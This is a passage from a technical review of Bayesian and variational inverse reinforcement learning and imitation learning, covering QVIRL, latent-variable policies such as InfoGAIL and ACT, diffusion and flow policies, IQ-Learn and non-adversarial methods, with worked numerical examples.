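
The correlations are essential because an expert's choices reveal only differences between Q-values. Suppose the drivers on the icy lane show that going slow is about one point better than going fast. The two Q-values could be −2 and −3, or 18 and 17. If each has a standard deviation of 10 and they are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 14, and the information about the one-point difference is mostly lost. With a correlation of 0.995, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.

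The next step is to derive the rewards, which requires the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussians isn't Gaussian and has no simple formula in general. Charles Clark found exact formulas for the mean and variance of the maximum of two in 1961. If a is the standard deviation of A − B, and α = (μ_A − μ_B)/a, then

E[max(A,B)] = μ_A Φ(α) + μ_B Φ(−α) + a φ(α)

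where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Take Q-values with means −2 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and no correlation. Their maximum has a mean of −1.80 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The mean is above −2 because the second action may turn out to be the better one.

With more than two actions, QVIRL treats this maximum as a Gaussian, takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the third Q-value, and repeats the step for each remaining Q-value. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) describes this procedure as a heuristic that needs little computation. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies the same method to uncertain terrain and notes that replacing each maximum with a Gaussian is the method's only approximation.

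An even simpler option is to use the Q-value with the highest mean and ignore the rest. In the example, this would put the value of the next state at −2, which is too low, so the inferred reward for getting there would be too high. Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut also works well in most cases and recommend it as a starting point.

The reward is now a weighted sum of Gaussians, and so is itself Gaussian. With one possible next state, whose maximum is V′, its variance is

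σ_R² = σ_Q² − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ² σ_V′²

If Q and V′ both have a standard deviation of 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward has a standard deviation of 13.5 when they are independent, but only 1.7 when their correlation is 0.99. A method that ignored the correlation between successive steps would greatly overstate the uncertainty about the reward.

### Fitting the distribution to the expert's choices

QVIRL also needs the probability of each expert action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no known formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation from *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020). For two actions whose Q-values differ by m on average, with variance v, it is

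p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

When m and β are both 1, the probability of the better action is 73% if v is 0, 69% if v is 2, and 54% if v is 100. Greater uncertainty moves the prediction closer to even odds, which keeps QVIRL from making confident predictions after one or two demonstrations. In a check with two actions, the approximation agreed reasonably well with an average over 10,000 random draws, though less well as the correlation decreased.

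The training loss is

L = −Σ log p(a|s) + KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

where q(R) is the derived distribution over rewards and p(R) the prior. In a small grid, the second term covers every state and action and there is no weight to tune. In continuous environments, QVIRL can evaluate it only on batches of transitions, and a weight λ returns. Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless list the absence of such a parameter among QVIRL's advantages over AVRIL. This λ does have a different role, since it balances the demonstrations against the prior. A poor choice can distort the posterior but can't separate the rewards from the Q-values.

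The loss resembles an ELBO, but an ELBO averages the *logarithm* of each action's probability over the possible Q-values, whereas QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability. The difference could matter when there is plenty of data. Suppose an expert chooses each of two actions 500 times in the same state. The true posterior would concentrate on Q-values that are nearly equal. QVIRL's formula gives a probability of one half whenever m is zero, whatever the variance, so the thousand choices do not favour a smaller v. QVIRL could therefore remain too uncertain, the opposite of AVRIL's fault, and a test with few demonstrations would not reveal this.

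### Comparison with the reference posterior

The main test used 100 random grids of 8 × 8 squares with known dynamics. An expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps in each grid, so at least 39 of the 64 squares had no demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference distribution. They gave AVRIL the dynamics too, and chose the λ that brought AVRIL's distribution closest to the reference on ten other grids.

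| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Difference from the reference in predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

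The distance in the first row is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row gives the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones.

QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's miss it almost half the time. A better choice of λ can't fix this, since the researchers had already tuned λ for closeness to the reference. The two methods differ much less in how well they predict actions, so a method can predict behaviour tolerably well even when its distribution over rewards is badly wrong.

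The error in the rewards matters when they are used to find a new policy. Bajgar and colleagues found the best policy for each method's mean reward and scored it on the true reward, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an optimal one. ValueWalk's policy scored 75.4, QVIRL's 70.8 and AVRIL's −22.2. AVRIL's score shows that optimising its mean reward can be worse than acting at random. The score does not measure the policy AVRIL normally uses, which comes directly from its Q-network and does well on several other tasks.

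### Using the uncertainty to avoid risk

A posterior over rewards can help an agent avoid actions that might turn out badly. In a nine-square example, QVIRL inferred the reward of one square from a single demonstration, with all other rewards given. That square lay on a short cut to the goal. With the unknown reward at its mean, the short cut was worth 8.0 and the way round 5.2. With the reward two standard deviations below its mean, the short cut was worth only 2.7, so a cautious agent would go round.

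The larger grids provide less support for this use. On these grids, the researchers also trained policies to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in each method's posterior, then measured the same quantity under the reference posterior. For QVIRL it rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the standard errors, while the return on the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. Even ValueWalk's worst-case return rose by only about two points, also within the standard errors. The posterior may have been too broad for training on the worst rewards to help much, since most squares had no demonstrations.

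AVRIL benefited much more. Its return on the true reward rose from −22.2 to 36.7, but its cautious policy still had a far lower return than either QVIRL policy.

### Larger tasks

On Lunar Lander and the highway simulator, QVIRL reached expert-like scores with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn or behaviour cloning, and its results varied less between runs. After a single demonstration, it also gave held-out expert actions a high probability, while the other methods overfitted. Its advantage shrank as demonstrations increased. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, compared with hours of sampling for ValueWalk.

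QVIRL had some help from its prior, which requires an assumption about the size of the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues set the prior's initial standard deviation to 50 on Lunar Lander and 1 on the highway to roughly match the rewards in each, but someone studying an unfamiliar expert might not know how large the rewards are. Bajgar and colleagues also gave QVIRL the β that had generated the demonstrations. When they tested wrong values of β on small grids, assuming a less reliable expert than the real one did less harm than assuming a more reliable one. With few demonstrations, assuming a less reliable expert even improved the predictions.

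On both Atari games, QVIRL scored slightly below IQ-Learn, though within the margin of error. QVIRL gave the expert's held-out actions a higher average log-probability than IQ-Learn did, with −2.09 against −12.43 on Pong and −5.19 against −8.99 on Space Invaders. However, both games have six actions, so giving each action the same probability would have produced an average of −1.79, better than either method.

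These experiments show that QVIRL can learn from raw pixels, but they don't test its distribution over rewards, because no reference posterior is available at that scale. The prior also took considerable design work. It compares screens by small image patches, movement between frames and overall layout, with weights the researchers set separately for each game.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

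In *active* inverse reinforcement learning, the learner uses its uncertainty to choose a starting state, and the expert demonstrates from there. The learner can choose the state by *expected information gain*, which estimates how much the expert's response would reduce uncertainty about the reward, averaged over possible responses. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts this criterion to complete trajectories. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related criterion to bound the expected number of queries needed for a policy that is probably close to optimal.

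Bajgar and colleagues tested the idea on random grids with up to 30 queries, each answered with five steps. Choosing queries with QVIRL worked almost as well as with ValueWalk. With AVRIL, progress was much slower and stopped after about ten queries, as one would expect if AVRIL's variance hardly responds to new data. AVRIL also has no distribution over Q-values, so the researchers had to sample rewards and compute the Q-values for each one, which is practical only in small environments with known dynamics.

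On Lunar Lander, QVIRL began with one demonstration and chose each query from 100 candidate states. It learned substantially faster when it chose queries by information gain, or by a criterion that targets the risk of poor performance, than when it chose them at random. Random choice was the only comparison because no reference posterior was available. The set-up requires an expert who can start from any state on request, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with patients.

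### Uncertainty away from the expert's path

QVIRL's Gaussians are still an approximation. ValueWalk's samples on small grids were sometimes strongly skewed, and some pairs of rewards had a sharp limit on their ratio, which no Gaussian can reproduce. The kernel is never negative, so the neural-network version also can't represent a negative correlation between two Q-values. On the grid with a goal worth 100, QVIRL's reward distributions roughly matched the means and variances of the samples but not always their shapes.

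Random transitions also make QVIRL's inferred rewards noisy in continuous environments, because by default it uses the recorded next state instead of averaging over all possible next states. AVRIL had the same problem on the icy lane. With a model of the dynamics or a simulator, QVIRL could compute this average.

The main limitation for offline use is that training shapes the distribution only where there are transitions to train on. In a small grid with known dynamics, QVIRL can apply the prior to every state. In a continuous environment with only expert demonstrations, nothing ensures that its uncertainty estimates are sensible in states the expert avoided, where a cautious policy needs them most. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding transitions from elsewhere, such as trial runs of the learned policy or existing recordings of non-experts. These transitions only need to show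 what happens after an action, not which action is good. In intensive care, where trial runs are ruled out, they would have to come from existing records of other treatment decisions.

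## Hidden variables for styles of behaviour

AVRIL and QVIRL explain all the demonstrations with a single reward function. But demonstrations can also differ because experts choose different good ways to do the same task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. In another group of variational methods, the hidden variable represents this choice.

### Two ways round an obstacle

In the earlier example, drivers pass an obstacle in the road on either side. Suppose half of them steer at about −1, to the left, and half at about +1, to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. A bell curve fitted to this data by maximum likelihood has a mean of 0, right at the obstacle, and a variance of 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. If the obstacle covers steering values from −0.5 to 0.5, a policy that samples from this curve crashes 38% of the time, and one that always takes the mean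 crashes every time.

A hidden variable z with two values, left and right, solves the problem:

p(a|s) = ½ N(a; −1, 0.1²) + ½ N(a; 1, 0.1²)

The policy draws z and then steers close to the matching centre. The average log-density of the drivers' actions rises from −1.42 to 0.19. The demonstrations don't need labels, because Bayes' rule assigns an action of 0.9 almost entirely to the right-hand group.

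A *conditional variational autoencoder* does the same with neural networks. Its encoder infers z from the state and the expert's action, and its decoder turns the state and z back into an action. Most methods keep z fixed for a complete run or predict several actions at once, because a policy that drew a new z at every step could start to the left and then swerve right.

### What each divergence does with two modes

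Each distinct way of acting is a *mode*, or peak, of the expert's distribution. The choice of divergence matters only when the policy can't match every mode.

Ke and colleagues studied this with a single decision between three actions. The expert picks the first two equally often and never the third. The learner can always pick the first, always pick the second, or use a mixture that sometimes includes the third. On the road, the third action would be driving straight on. If the mixture goes left 45% of the time, right 45% and straight on 10%, the divergences are:

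| Learner | Forward KL (expert to policy) | Reverse KL (policy to expert) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mixture | 0.11 | infinite | 0.04 |

Minimising forward KL favours *mode covering*, which keeps all the expert's modes even if the policy sometimes crashes. Minimising reverse KL favours *mode dropping*, which is safer here. When Ke and colleagues compared all the available policies exactly, the best policy under reverse KL kept a single mode, while the best under the other two divergences was the mixture. The contrast was weaker when they trained policies by gradient steps. The policy trained with reverse KL put 77% of the probability on one of the expert's actions but still chose the forbidden action 17% of the time, against 22% for the other two.

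Minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence can lead to either mode-covering or mode-seeking behaviour. In the example above, the divergence is lower for the mixture only when the mixture drives straight on less than half the time. With the bell curves from the road, it is lower for a narrow curve on one side (0.22) than for the wide one in the middle (about 0.40). This may be why papers disagree about it. Ke and colleagues generally describe it as covering modes, whereas Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, call it mode-seeking.

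Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL, and GAIL minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's log-odds reward makes its policy minimise reverse KL. Ke and colleagues also connect total variation distance with DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches.

### An autoencoder joined to GAIL

Wang and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of cloning and GAIL. An autoencoder trained by cloning could represent many behaviours but failed once it drifted away from the demonstrations. GAIL was more robust but reproduced only some of the behaviours.

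The method first trains an autoencoder on complete demonstrations. The encoder reads the sequence of states and outputs a Gaussian distribution over an *embedding* z, a list of 20 or 30 numbers. One decoder predicts each action from the current state and z, and another predicts the next state. The loss is the usual negative ELBO.

The second stage is a version of GAIL in which both the policy and the discriminator receive the embedding z. Each round encodes some demonstrations and runs the policy once with each embedding. The discriminator then compares the run with the demonstration that produced the embedding, so a policy that always passes on the left gets a low reward when z came from a driver who passed on the right. To speed up training, the new policy learns only a correction to the cloned policy's average action.

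Wang and colleagues show that, if the encoder returns the true posterior, the generator minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence that is computed separately for each z and then averaged. When z determines which way the expert went, the generator has only one mode to match for each z, so there are no other modes for it to drop. The argument depends on how informative z is, because the original problem would return if the encoder gave both kinds of driver the same embedding.

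They tested the method on three simulated bodies:

- **A robot arm** reached for targets after training on 1,500 demonstrations. The cloned autoencoder was good enough by itself, and blending two embeddings produced a reach to a point in between.
- **A two-legged walker** learned from 1,200 demonstrations by 60 policies with different speeds and gaits. Cloning did poorly in general. GAIL without embeddings blended the gaits together and showed much less variety. The combined method matched the demonstrators' speeds better than the cloned autoencoder did.
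- **A humanoid** with 62 degrees of freedom learned from 250 demonstrations in six walking styles. The cloned policy imitated them reasonably well but often fell, and adversarial training greatly reduced the falls.

The evidence for robustness is better than the evidence for variety. Falls are easy to count, but the comparison of variety with plain GAIL relies on videos. The measured speeds capture variety only partly, since very different gaits can have the same speed.

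### Making the code recoverable

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) adds a hidden variable to GAIL without encoding any demonstrations. Its policy π(a|s,c) receives a code c, which is drawn at random at the start of each run and then kept fixed. GAIL's objective alone would not reward the policy for using the code, because the discriminator only scores how much the behaviour looks like the expert's.

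InfoGAIL therefore trains another network, Q(c|s,a), to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and rewards the policy when the guess is right. The added term is

L = E[log Q(c|s,a)] + H(c)

where H(c) is the entropy of the code. L is a variational lower bound on the *mutual information* between the code and the behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other. With three equally likely codes, L is zero if Q can only guess at random and log 3 = 1.10 if it is always right.

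In the main illustration, a point moves around a plane, and the unlabelled demonstrations trace three different circles. A policy trained by behavioural cloning drifted off the circles, and GAIL moved in circles but averaged the three. InfoGAIL reproduced all three, one for each value of its code.

However, a recoverable code needn't correspond to a style that a person would recognise. With two codes, the policy could pass on the left for one and on the right for the other. It could also pass on the left for both, closely for one and widely for the other, and Q would recover the codes just as well. Only the discriminator discourages this, by penalising the policy for never passing on the right. The user must also choose the number of codes and their frequencies in advance. Ke and colleagues object that learning every mode converges too slowly when there are many, and that one good mode is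 enough for many tasks.

During training, InfoGAIL's Q takes the learner's behaviour as input, whereas the encoder of Wang and colleagues takes demonstrations. An encoder of demonstrations can also turn a single new demonstration into an embedding that the policy uses to imitate it.

### ACT and its unused code

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), the best-known conditional autoencoder in robotics, for a pair of inexpensive robot arms. With about ten minutes of demonstrations, ACT learned tasks such as slotting in a battery and succeeded 80–90% of the time.

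ACT predicts a *chunk* of future actions instead of one, which leaves fewer decisions at which errors can build up. Chunking also helps with pauses, which a policy that sees only the present moment can't time. During training, the encoder compresses the demonstrated chunk and the joint positions into a *style variable* z, and the decoder reconstructs the chunk from z, the joint positions and the camera images. When the robot acts, there is no demonstrated chunk to encode, so ACT sets z to zero, the mean of the prior, rather than sampling it. ACT therefore always responds to the same observation with the same chunk.

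An experiment in the original paper nevertheless suggested that the encoder was essential. Without it, average success on two simulated tasks with human demonstrations fell from 35.3% to 2%. Bo Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the experiment and did not reproduce the drop. Over ten pairs of training runs with the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6. The encoder may still help or hurt a little, but the interval excludes a benefit close to the published 33 points.

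In another set of runs on one task, Bo Kang replaced the encoder's output with random noise during training. The policy succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% without it. The cause of the published result is still unknown, although training length and the choice of saved model to test could each reverse the ranking.

The code z is probably unused because of the training loss, which adds the average error in the reconstructed actions to ten times the KL divergence from the prior. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove that identifying one of K equally likely modes without error requires a divergence of at least log K. For left and right that is 0.69, which adds 6.9 to ACT's loss, while knowing the side would reduce the average steering error on the road by only about 0.9. The loss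 is therefore lower when the model ignores z, an outcome known as *posterior collapse*. On ACT's own tasks there is even less to gain, since Bo Kang measured a total reconstruction error of about 0.09.

A smaller penalty lets z carry more information, but that doesn't help if the robot always sets z to zero. In a task designed to include a choice, Bo Kang found that a low penalty could improve reconstruction but didn't improve success. *ACiT* (2026), a newer robot policy, still keeps the encoder and sets z to zero when acting.

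### Diffusion and flow policies

A *diffusion policy* replaces the single hidden variable with a long chain. It takes a demonstrated action a₀ (or a chunk) and adds a little noise at each of K steps:

a_k = √(1 − η_k) a_{k−1} + √η_k ε

where η_k sets the amount of noise, until almost nothing of the action remains. The noisy versions a₁ to a_K are the hidden variables. This fixed procedure takes the place of the encoder, so there is no encoder to train and no posterior to collapse. The decoder starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the observation. The ELBO for the chain is

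log p(a₀|s) ≥ E[ log p(a₀|a₁,s) − Σ KL(q(a_{k−1}|a_k,a₀) ‖ p(a_{k−1}|a_k,s)) ] − KL(q(a_K|a₀) ‖ p(a_K))

where the sum runs from k = 2 to K. The last term contains nothing to train. The distributions inside the sum are all Gaussian, and if their variances are fixed, each divergence is just a scaled squared distance between two means. The network can compute the right mean if it knows the noise in a_k. Up to a weight for each step, maximising the bound therefore means minimising

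E ‖ε − ε_θ(a_k, k, s)‖²

where ε is now the total noise in a_k and ε_θ is the network's prediction of it. Many implementations drop the weights, which gives a reweighted version of the bound. Either way, training is ordinary regression on recorded data, with no adversary. A diffusion policy is still a form of behaviour cloning, and its errors can compound.

*Flow* policies, as described in *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), are similar. Training mixes an action a with noise z to give ta + (1 − t)z, for a random t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction a − z. To act, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in a few steps.

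Squared error made the simple policy drive into the obstacle, but here it averages only over actions that could have produced the noisy sample. If we ignore the drivers' small spread of 0.1, a flow sample at 0.2 when t is 0.5 could still end up on either side, and the average action is 0.38. If the sample has reached 0.5 by the time t is 0.8, the average is almost exactly 1, so a small offset in the starting noise has led to a definite choice of side.

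### Codes for whole policies

Some recent methods use the hidden variable to generate an entire policy. *Latent Weight Diffusion* (Hegde, Salhotra and colleagues, 2024) encodes a stretch of demonstration into a code and decodes the code into the weights of a small neural network, which controls the robot. It uses a tiny KL penalty, between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶, so the codes keep their information. The codes no longer follow the Gaussian prior, so a diffusion model learns their actual distribution. This avoids ACT's problem of having to choose a code when there is no demonstration to encode.

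The generated network also reacts to each new state, whereas an ordinary diffusion policy carries out a fixed chunk of actions before observing the state again. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the two methods performed about equally when each ran for 16 steps at a time with little disturbance. At 128 steps, the generated networks succeeded much more often. On ten other tasks, they matched the diffusion policy with about 1/45 of the computation per step.

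Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, compute a code for a policy from a sample of the states and actions it produces. They criticise earlier embeddings, including those of Wang and colleagues, because policies with nearby codes need not behave similarly. They add a *contrastive* loss to training, which places the codes of policies with similar total rewards close together. A user can then specify the rewards a new policy should achieve and search for its code by gradient steps, without retraining. Unlike learning from demonstrations alone, this method requires recorded rewards as well as behaviour.

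### Do these policies succeed because they model several modes?

Early work credited the success of diffusion policies partly to their ability to represent several modes. Pan and colleagues tested this on 28 benchmarks, mostly of robot manipulation, by comparing flow policies with regression policies that used the same network architectures. Earlier comparisons had not matched the architectures. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, which demanded precision and weren't the ones known for having several solutions.

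They then replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging left and right would be disastrous on the road, but success rates hardly changed:

| Task | Starting noise set to zero | Random starting noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

This shows that the trained policies had no widely separated modes, but the demonstrations may still have had some, because a policy that had dropped a mode would pass the same test. In Push-T, all the samples from a symmetrical position did go to one side.

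In another test, Pan and colleagues removed the variation from the data by recording new demonstrations of Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task, from a flow policy that always gave the same response to the same observation. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%. With the original human demonstrations, the scores had been 78% and 58%, so the gap fell from 20 points to 8. Multiple modes in the data can't explain the remaining 8 points, but variation in the human data may explain much of the original gap. The gap may also have shrunk because regression copies a neural network more easily than a person.

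To find what else helps, Pan and colleagues built a regression policy with two steps. The first predicts an action from the observation. The second, trained on demonstrated actions with added noise, takes that prediction multiplied by 0.9 and corrects it. This policy doesn't learn a distribution, yet it roughly matched flow. On LIBERO-10, a set of robot tasks, it scored 82.2%, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for ordinary regression with squared error. Neither the noise nor the second step was enough alone. Pan and colleagues conclude that flow policies benefit mainly from refining an action in steps, with noise added during training.

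Datres and colleagues counted clusters of action chunks recorded from similar observations in the demonstrations. With chunks of 30 actions, they estimated an average of 1.005 modes for Push-T, 1.027 for LIBERO and 1.231 for Kitchen, although researchers had used all three to evaluate policies designed for several modes. Pan and colleagues offer a likely reason: observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrations rarely contain different actions for nearly the same observation. If one driver approaches the obstacle slightly left of centre and another slightly right, a policy that switches sharply between the two positions can copy both drivers without a hidden variable.

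When there are several modes, averaging them is as harmful as the obstacle example suggests. Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, and regression failed every time on all four. It also failed every time on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. But one autoencoder policy that had collapsed to a single mode still succeeded in 85% of attempts on that robot. This supports Ke and colleagues' argument that a policy often needs only one good mode, as long as it doesn't average several.

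Covering every mode can reduce success. A flow policy maps starting noise to actions continuously, so some of the noise between the region that leads left and the region that leads right must lead into the obstacle. A steeper mapping makes this in-between region smaller. On the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, Datres and colleagues found almost no such region, and flow succeeded 100% and 99% of the time. On the tasks with 16 routes, about half of the noise sampled between routes led to invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%, although the policy represented nearly every route.

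*Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated city driving without a planned route, where both left and right turns can be valid. A basic diffusion policy could produce either turn but drove inconsistently. The paper proposes adding ordinary action regression as a second training task for the shared image-processing layers. The regression branch is not used when the car drives, so the policy can still produce either turn.

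## Fitting reward and policy together without a game

GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a classifier, while AVRIL and QVIRL infer a distribution over rewards. Some methods do neither and instead return one reward and one policy, aiming to improve a single quantity in every update. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) tested GAIL and related algorithms in a common set-up with automatic tuning. Its main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

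### One function for both

Most of these methods assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Such an expert has *soft* Q-values, which count future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. With β = 1, they determine both the policy and the reward:

π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The first line is the Boltzmann policy and the second is the implied reward. A single network for Q can therefore represent both, without the penalty that AVRIL needs to keep its two networks consistent.

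### From a saddle point to a maximum

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, apply this idea to Ho and Ermon's version of inverse reinforcement learning. Written with a reward r instead of a cost, the problem is

max over r, min over π: E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

They turn it into a problem over Q alone in three steps:

1. **Replace r with Q.** For any fixed policy, each reward function has exactly one soft Q-function, and each Q-function has exactly one reward. Searching over Q therefore covers every possible reward.
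2. **Remove the learner's visits.** E_π[r] + H(π) is the learner's discounted total of reward and entropy, which equals its average soft value at the starting state, E[V(s₀)].
3. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed Q, the minimum over π is the Boltzmann policy π_Q. Substituting it leaves Q as the only unknown.

The penalty ψ can take many forms. In most of their experiments, Garg and colleagues use the squared reward, averaged over the expert's state-action pairs. The objective is then

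max over Q: E_E[r_Q] − E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α) E_E[r_Q²]

where a larger α means a weaker penalty. With this penalty, the original problem minimises the *χ² divergence*, the expert's average of (ρ_π/ρ_E − 1)², minus the usual entropy bonus.

The first two terms are more familiar than they look. Along the expert's trajectories, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) collapses to V(s₀), as in reward shaping. So

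E_E[r_Q] − E[V(s₀)] = E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)]

This is the behaviour cloning objective with later steps discounted. When the averages are exact, IQ-Learn is therefore cloning plus a penalty on implied rewards, and only the penalty depends on the dynamics. Cloning alone determines the reward only up to shaping, and the penalty selects a version with small rewards, much as the prior does in AVRIL.

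In the earlier one-state example, the expert goes left 80% of the time and the episode then ends, so the reward equals the Q-value. With α = 5, the best Q-values are 0.25 for left and −1.01 for right, and the policy goes left 78% of the time. With α = ½, the Q-values shrink to 0.15 and −0.60, and the policy goes left 68% of the time. A strong penalty makes the policy more random than the expert. But the reward is still higher for left at the end of training, whereas GAIL's reward becomes equal for both actions.

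### Where alternation returns

If the Q-values are stored in a table, the objective is concave as long as every implied reward stays below 2α. Above 2α, a higher reward adds more to the penalty than to the first term, so the proof of concavity no longer applies. Garg and colleagues show that the implied rewards at the solution are always below 2α. With a neural network, the objective is generally not concave in the weights.

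Computing V also requires summing exp(Q) over all actions. This is easy with a few discrete actions, but when actions are continuous, as a robot's motor commands are, the sum becomes an integral with no general formula. For continuous actions, IQ-Learn therefore trains a separate policy network and alternates between improving Q with the policy fixed and using soft actor-critic (SAC) to move the policy towards π_Q.

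Garg and colleagues still call this version non-adversarial, but they prove that, under the same condition on the penalty, the policy update lowers the objective that the Q update raises, as in a min-max game. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes IQ-Learn as adversarial imitation. How closely the policy network tracks Q matters more than the classification. The network has an easier task than GAIL's policy, because Q already specifies the right action probabilities in each state. The procedure behaves like maximisation over Q if the network matches those probabilities closely after every update, but if it lags behind, Q trains against an outdated policy.

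Another weakness of the χ² penalty is that the best reward for a given learner, 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), falls without limit where the learner often goes and the expert rarely does. A later method, LS-IQ, keeps the best reward bounded by also penalising squared rewards on the learner's own state-action pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues use this mixed penalty to fine-tune language models on reference answers. They derive the implicit reward from the ratio between the probabilities that the new and previous versions of the model give an answer. No state follows the answer, so there is no next-state value to subtract when computing the reward.

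### IQ-Learn in practice

In IQ-Learn, estimating E[V(s₀)] from starting states alone led to overfitting, so Garg and colleagues average V(s) − γV(s′) over many transitions, which in theory gives the same value. The offline version takes these transitions from the demonstrations, while the online version takes half from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own experience.

With one demonstration on each of five simulated locomotion tasks, the online version reached 93% to 100% of the expert's score. On Humanoid it reached 98%, compared with 4% for GAIL and 12% for ValueDICE. With 20 demonstrations, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL and ValueDICE stayed near random play. On the Hopper task, the implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, although this doesn't show how well a new agent would learn from them.

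### Replacing the game with a bound

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) keeps the discriminator but changes how the policy uses it. The method minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), with both occupancy measures normalised to sum to 1. The discriminator's log-odds, log(ρ_E/ρ_π), can serve as the reward, but a large policy update makes them outdated, so the usual convergence arguments for adversarial methods require small policy updates.

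Arenz and Neumann hold the current policy π̃ fixed inside the reward and charge the new policy π for departing from it:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) ≤ E_π[log(ρ_π̃/ρ_E)] + KL(trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of π̃)

The two sides are equal when π = π̃. Any policy that lowers the right side therefore lowers the divergence, however large the step. The next round fits a new classifier and obtains a new bound.

In Arenz and Neumann's version of this objective, the policy maximises entropy plus the reward log(ρ_E/ρ_π̃) + log π̃(a|s). An optimal AIRL discriminator learns exactly this reward as its f, so they conclude that AIRL is a non-adversarial method. They reject Fu and colleagues' original argument that AIRL's discriminator follows the gradient of maximum likelihood, showing that this holds only if the learner already matches the expert. The only practical difference from an ordinary adversarial method is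 the penalty for departing from the previous policy, and they accept that this difference may be hard to see in experiments.

But their proof gives this penalty too little weight. The divergence between trajectories adds up the policy changes over all steps, whereas the published objective takes their discounted average, which is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, so the right side is no longer an upper bound.

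Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms once and then stays there. The expert chooses room A 80% of the time, the current policy chooses it 60% of the time, and γ is 0.99. The divergence is 0.105. The published objective favours a policy that almost always chooses room A. For a policy that always does, the supposed upper bound on the divergence is −0.28, but the actual divergence is 0.22, about twice that of the current policy. The objective counts the reward for being in room A at every step, but counts the penalty for changing the policy only once.

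Penalizing the total change restores the bound. Without this penalty, small steps still work because the objective and the divergence have the same slope at the current policy. But adversarial methods also need small steps, so the claimed advantage over them disappears.

Arenz and Neumann also derived an offline algorithm, O-NAIL, and compared it with ValueDICE on four locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah, O-NAIL made 1,000 updates to Q and then 10,000 to the policy in each round, while ValueDICE made five updates to Q and one to the policy. O-NAIL appeared clearly better when both methods started from a cloned policy. With the same settings but a random start, O-NAIL failed to learn, while ValueDICE performed about as well as before. Arenz and Neumann say they did not intend the test to demonstrate a practical advantage.

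### A guarantee for each reward update

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, use a separate network for the reward, r_θ. Let π_θ be the policy that maximises this reward plus entropy. The identity behind IQ-Learn then gives the likelihood of the demonstrations as

ℓ(θ) = E_E[log π_θ(a|s)] = E_E[r_θ] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

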